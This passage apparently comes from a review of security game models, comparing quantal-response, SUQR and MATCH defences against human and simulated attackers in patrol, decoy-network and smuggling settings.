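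The quantal model fitted badly. A statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of players' choices in 83 of the 100 tables. The test is rough with 25 to 42 people spread over eight gates, since a few choices of an unlikely gate are enough to cause a rejection. But the quantal defence won in only 3 of the 17 tables where the test did not reject the model.

Pita and colleagues then retested the quantal model on 15 of the 42 tables that MATCH had won. They estimated a separate $\lambda$ for each table from the players' earlier choices and had 41 people play against both defences. MATCH was still significantly better in 8 tables, with no significant difference in the other 7. Since the quantal model had lost in all 15 before, these results are weak evidence of how refitting would do in general. The estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that suits one set of payoffs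 can be badly wrong for another.

### Which approach wins

Nguyen and colleagues returned to the question a year later with SUQR. They selected 22 new payoff tables in which the competing defences differed, and at least 45 people played each table. In total, the study covers 547 people and 11,102 games.

| Players and game | SUQR defence significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
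|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights from the 8-target game | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The reversal probably has more to do with how each defence scores targets for the attacker than with the logit rule. Both quantal defences assume logit choice, but the one that lost to MATCH scores targets by expected payoff, which fits players much less well than a SUQR score does. The SUQR defence also did best when the players and the game resembled the ones used to fit its weights. Its lead shrank when the players were experts or the game was larger, and grew again after refitting.

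Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of MATCH that measures the attacker's mistakes by SUQR's better score and picks $\beta$ by simulating SUQR attackers. The SUQR defence beat this version on 5 tables and lost on 3, which is close to a draw. But this version also depends on a fitted model, and avoiding that dependence is the main reason to use MATCH.

On this evidence, a SUQR defence is the better choice for a defender who has recent data from similar attackers, collected under varied patrols. MATCH is safer when the defender has no such data, or has data only from a quite different setting. Neither study tested MATCH on routes. Its guarantee could in principle apply to them, but it would need a separate constraint for every route, and a city has far too many routes to list.

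### Planning for errors and getting them wrong

Rahman and colleagues ask how much a defender loses by assuming the wrong rationality parameter $\lambda$ for a quantal attacker. They used decoy games on 8 and 16 nodes and scored the software flaws in each on two versions of a standard severity scale, which gave four games. In each game they computed a defence for each of six assumed values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50 and ran it against simulated attackers with each of the same six values, 144 cases in all. The quantal defence had a smaller loss than the classical one in every case, even when the defender assumed 0.5 and the true value was 50.

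The gain varies a lot. In the 16-node game on the newer scale, it is between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or less than 1 per cent. On the older scale, the classical defence loses about 80 against a quantal attacker, while a quantal defence planned for $\lambda = 2$ loses 65.5 against an attacker with that $\lambda$, about 18 per cent less.

Rahman and colleagues also varied five features of the 16-node game, such as the reward for a capture and the cost of decoys, over five values each. The quantal defence won in all 25 settings, by 46 to 175 per cent. Their abstract seems to apply these percentages to the 144 cases as well, but they come only from the 25 settings, and each setting has its own payoff scale. The percentages also depend on where zero lies on that scale, so a gain of 0.2 is 0.3 per cent of a loss of 77 but 80 per cent of a loss of 0.25. With the main game's own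 values for captures and escapes, the gain is over 70 per cent, far above what either 16-node game shows directly, probably because of the rescaling. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a real defender would gain. Rahman and colleagues stress the consistency of the result more than its size.

### Why ties account for the gain

In the 16-node game on the newer scale, the quantal and classical defences protect the same five computers in nearly the same proportions. Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal defence to win by spreading decoys over more computers, but it wins because of how the classical defence handles ties.

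A classical defence tends to produce ties. The defender raises the coverage of the attacker's favourite target until another target is just as attractive, then covers both, and continues until the budget runs out. The calculated loss is then correct only if the attacker chooses the tied target that is best for the defender, as with the two roads at a coverage of 0.60. In the 16-node game, five servers and gateways tie, and the defender's calculated loss is 76.92. A quantal attacker hits all five equally often, including two gateways where the defender loses 78.2 each, so the actual loss is about 77.4. The gap is much larger on the older scale because nine targets tie there, with losses from 63.1 to 91.7.

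This also explains why the defender's guess at $\lambda$ matters so little. The classical defence relies on the same mistaken assumption about ties whatever the attacker's true $\lambda$ is. Any quantal defence avoids this mistake because its calculation includes the attacks on the less convenient targets.

When two targets tie, a small shift of coverage doesn't reliably steer an attacker who errs, and a shift large enough to do so increases the loss at the other target. Suppose the police want 95 per cent of smugglers with $\lambda = 2$ to take the road to B. For odds of 19 to 1, the payoff from B has to exceed the payoff from A by $\ln 19 / 2$, or about 1.47. That takes coverage of 0.75 on the road to A, instead of the 0.60 at which the roads tie. The loss from smugglers who go to B then rises from 1.20 to 1.49, because B has less protection.

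In a zero-sum game, targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so how the attacker breaks ties doesn't matter. The Mumbai game and Ford and colleagues' route game are both zero-sum, so a quantal defence can gain in them by exploiting predictable mistakes but not by handling ties better. It should gain more in smuggling, where a route that is worth little to the smuggler can do the public great harm.

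### Attackers who don't follow the logit rule

In all 144 cases the attacker follows a logit rule, even when the defender has the wrong $\lambda$. Rahman and colleagues therefore fixed one quantal defence, planned for $\lambda = 2$, and ran it against 18 simulated attackers, several of whom choose in different ways. Some make Gaussian errors. Others consider any target within half a point of the best and choose among these either at random or to hurt the defender most. The quantal defence beat the classical one against 12 of the 18 attackers and effectively tied against 2.

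It lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four attackers who put most of their probability on a single best target. One attacks the best target most of the time and otherwise picks at random. Another works out the best response to a defender who places decoys uniformly. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against the attacker who breaks near-ties in the most harmful way, the kind of deviation MATCH was designed for. The study didn't run MATCH, so we can't tell which defence would do better against this attacker.

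A defender who is unsure of $\lambda$ can also plan for the average or the worst case over the whole range. In the 16-node game, both options improved on the defence for $\lambda = 2$ by only about a tenth of a point, and only against the most rational attackers. Rahman and colleagues suggest $\lambda = 5$ for a defender who plans for a single value.

All of these attackers are simulated, and each chooses one computer to attack. The study's networks are small, and both contain copies of the same eight software flaws. Ties could be a worse problem when attackers choose routes, since a city offers many nearly identical routes to the same target. But a quantal attacker also spreads attacks over routes that share roads, and the study has no results for that case.

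### Real attackers, adaptation and changing defences

A smuggler has more at stake than someone who earns a cent per point, so the laboratory evidence may not carry over to real attackers. The best available check is the data from intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than the online workers and earned a higher expected payoff in 34 of 44 games. The experts also gave coverage less weight relative to reward. Ten percentage points of coverage deterred them as much as a 2.0-point drop in reward, compared with a 2.7-point drop for the workers.

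Even so, a defence that Nguyen and colleagues had fitted to the workers beat the classical one against the experts. This suggests that training doesn't remove the errors that defences based on quantal models exploit. But there were only 27 experts, and they played the same game on a screen for small stakes. The data may also overstate how careful attackers are, because experimenters discard people who pick obviously bad options, while a real police force has to deal with careless smugglers too. Ford and colleagues dropped 157 of their 551 recruits, some for this reason and some for not finishing.

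Attackers may also learn. Most of these experiments prevent this by design, since players in the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Ford and colleagues saw no results until the end. If practice makes attackers more rational, the defender's loss from an outdated model seems modest. In the example with two roads, once the smuggler stops making errors, the defender loses 1.59 with the defence for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.22 with the classical defence.

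A deliberate attempt to mislead the defender is harder to deal with. Suppose a smuggling ring faces two parallel roads, with a coverage weight of 4 and one checkpoint to divide between them. The first road is more attractive by one unit, so without coverage the ring would send 73 per cent of its loads that way. If it sends 73 per cent along the other road while the police collect data, the police will put extra coverage on the wrong road. Once the ring returns to its usual habits, 54 per cent of its loads get through, compared with 48.5 per cent if the police had the right model. The ring has to use the worse road in the meantime, so the trick makes sense only for a group large enough to coordinate and patient enough to wait, and a lone poacher has little reason to try it.

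The most serious objection is that scores fitted under one defence may fail under another, since they are fitted to choose a new defence. The experiments give this objection some support. When Pita and colleagues refitted $\lambda$ for 15 tables and played the new defences, the test rejected the model's forecasts in all 15. SUQR's weight on coverage changed from −9.85 to −15.29 when the game grew from 8 targets to 24. On networks, the accuracy of models fitted to data from the worst-case defence was a poor guide to how well their defences would perform.

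Defenders can refit the model after every change of patrol, as Yang proposes for poaching, and vary patrols enough to reveal how attackers react. In the game with 24 targets, refitting improved the SUQR defence's record against MATCH from 8 wins and 3 losses to 11 wins and 1 loss. Refitting works only if attacks are frequent enough to supply a few hundred observations between changes of patrol; that refit used 388. A park with thousands of snares can supply them, but a city guarding against a single large attack would have to rely on a method such as MATCH or on a quantal defence with a borrowed $\lambda$.
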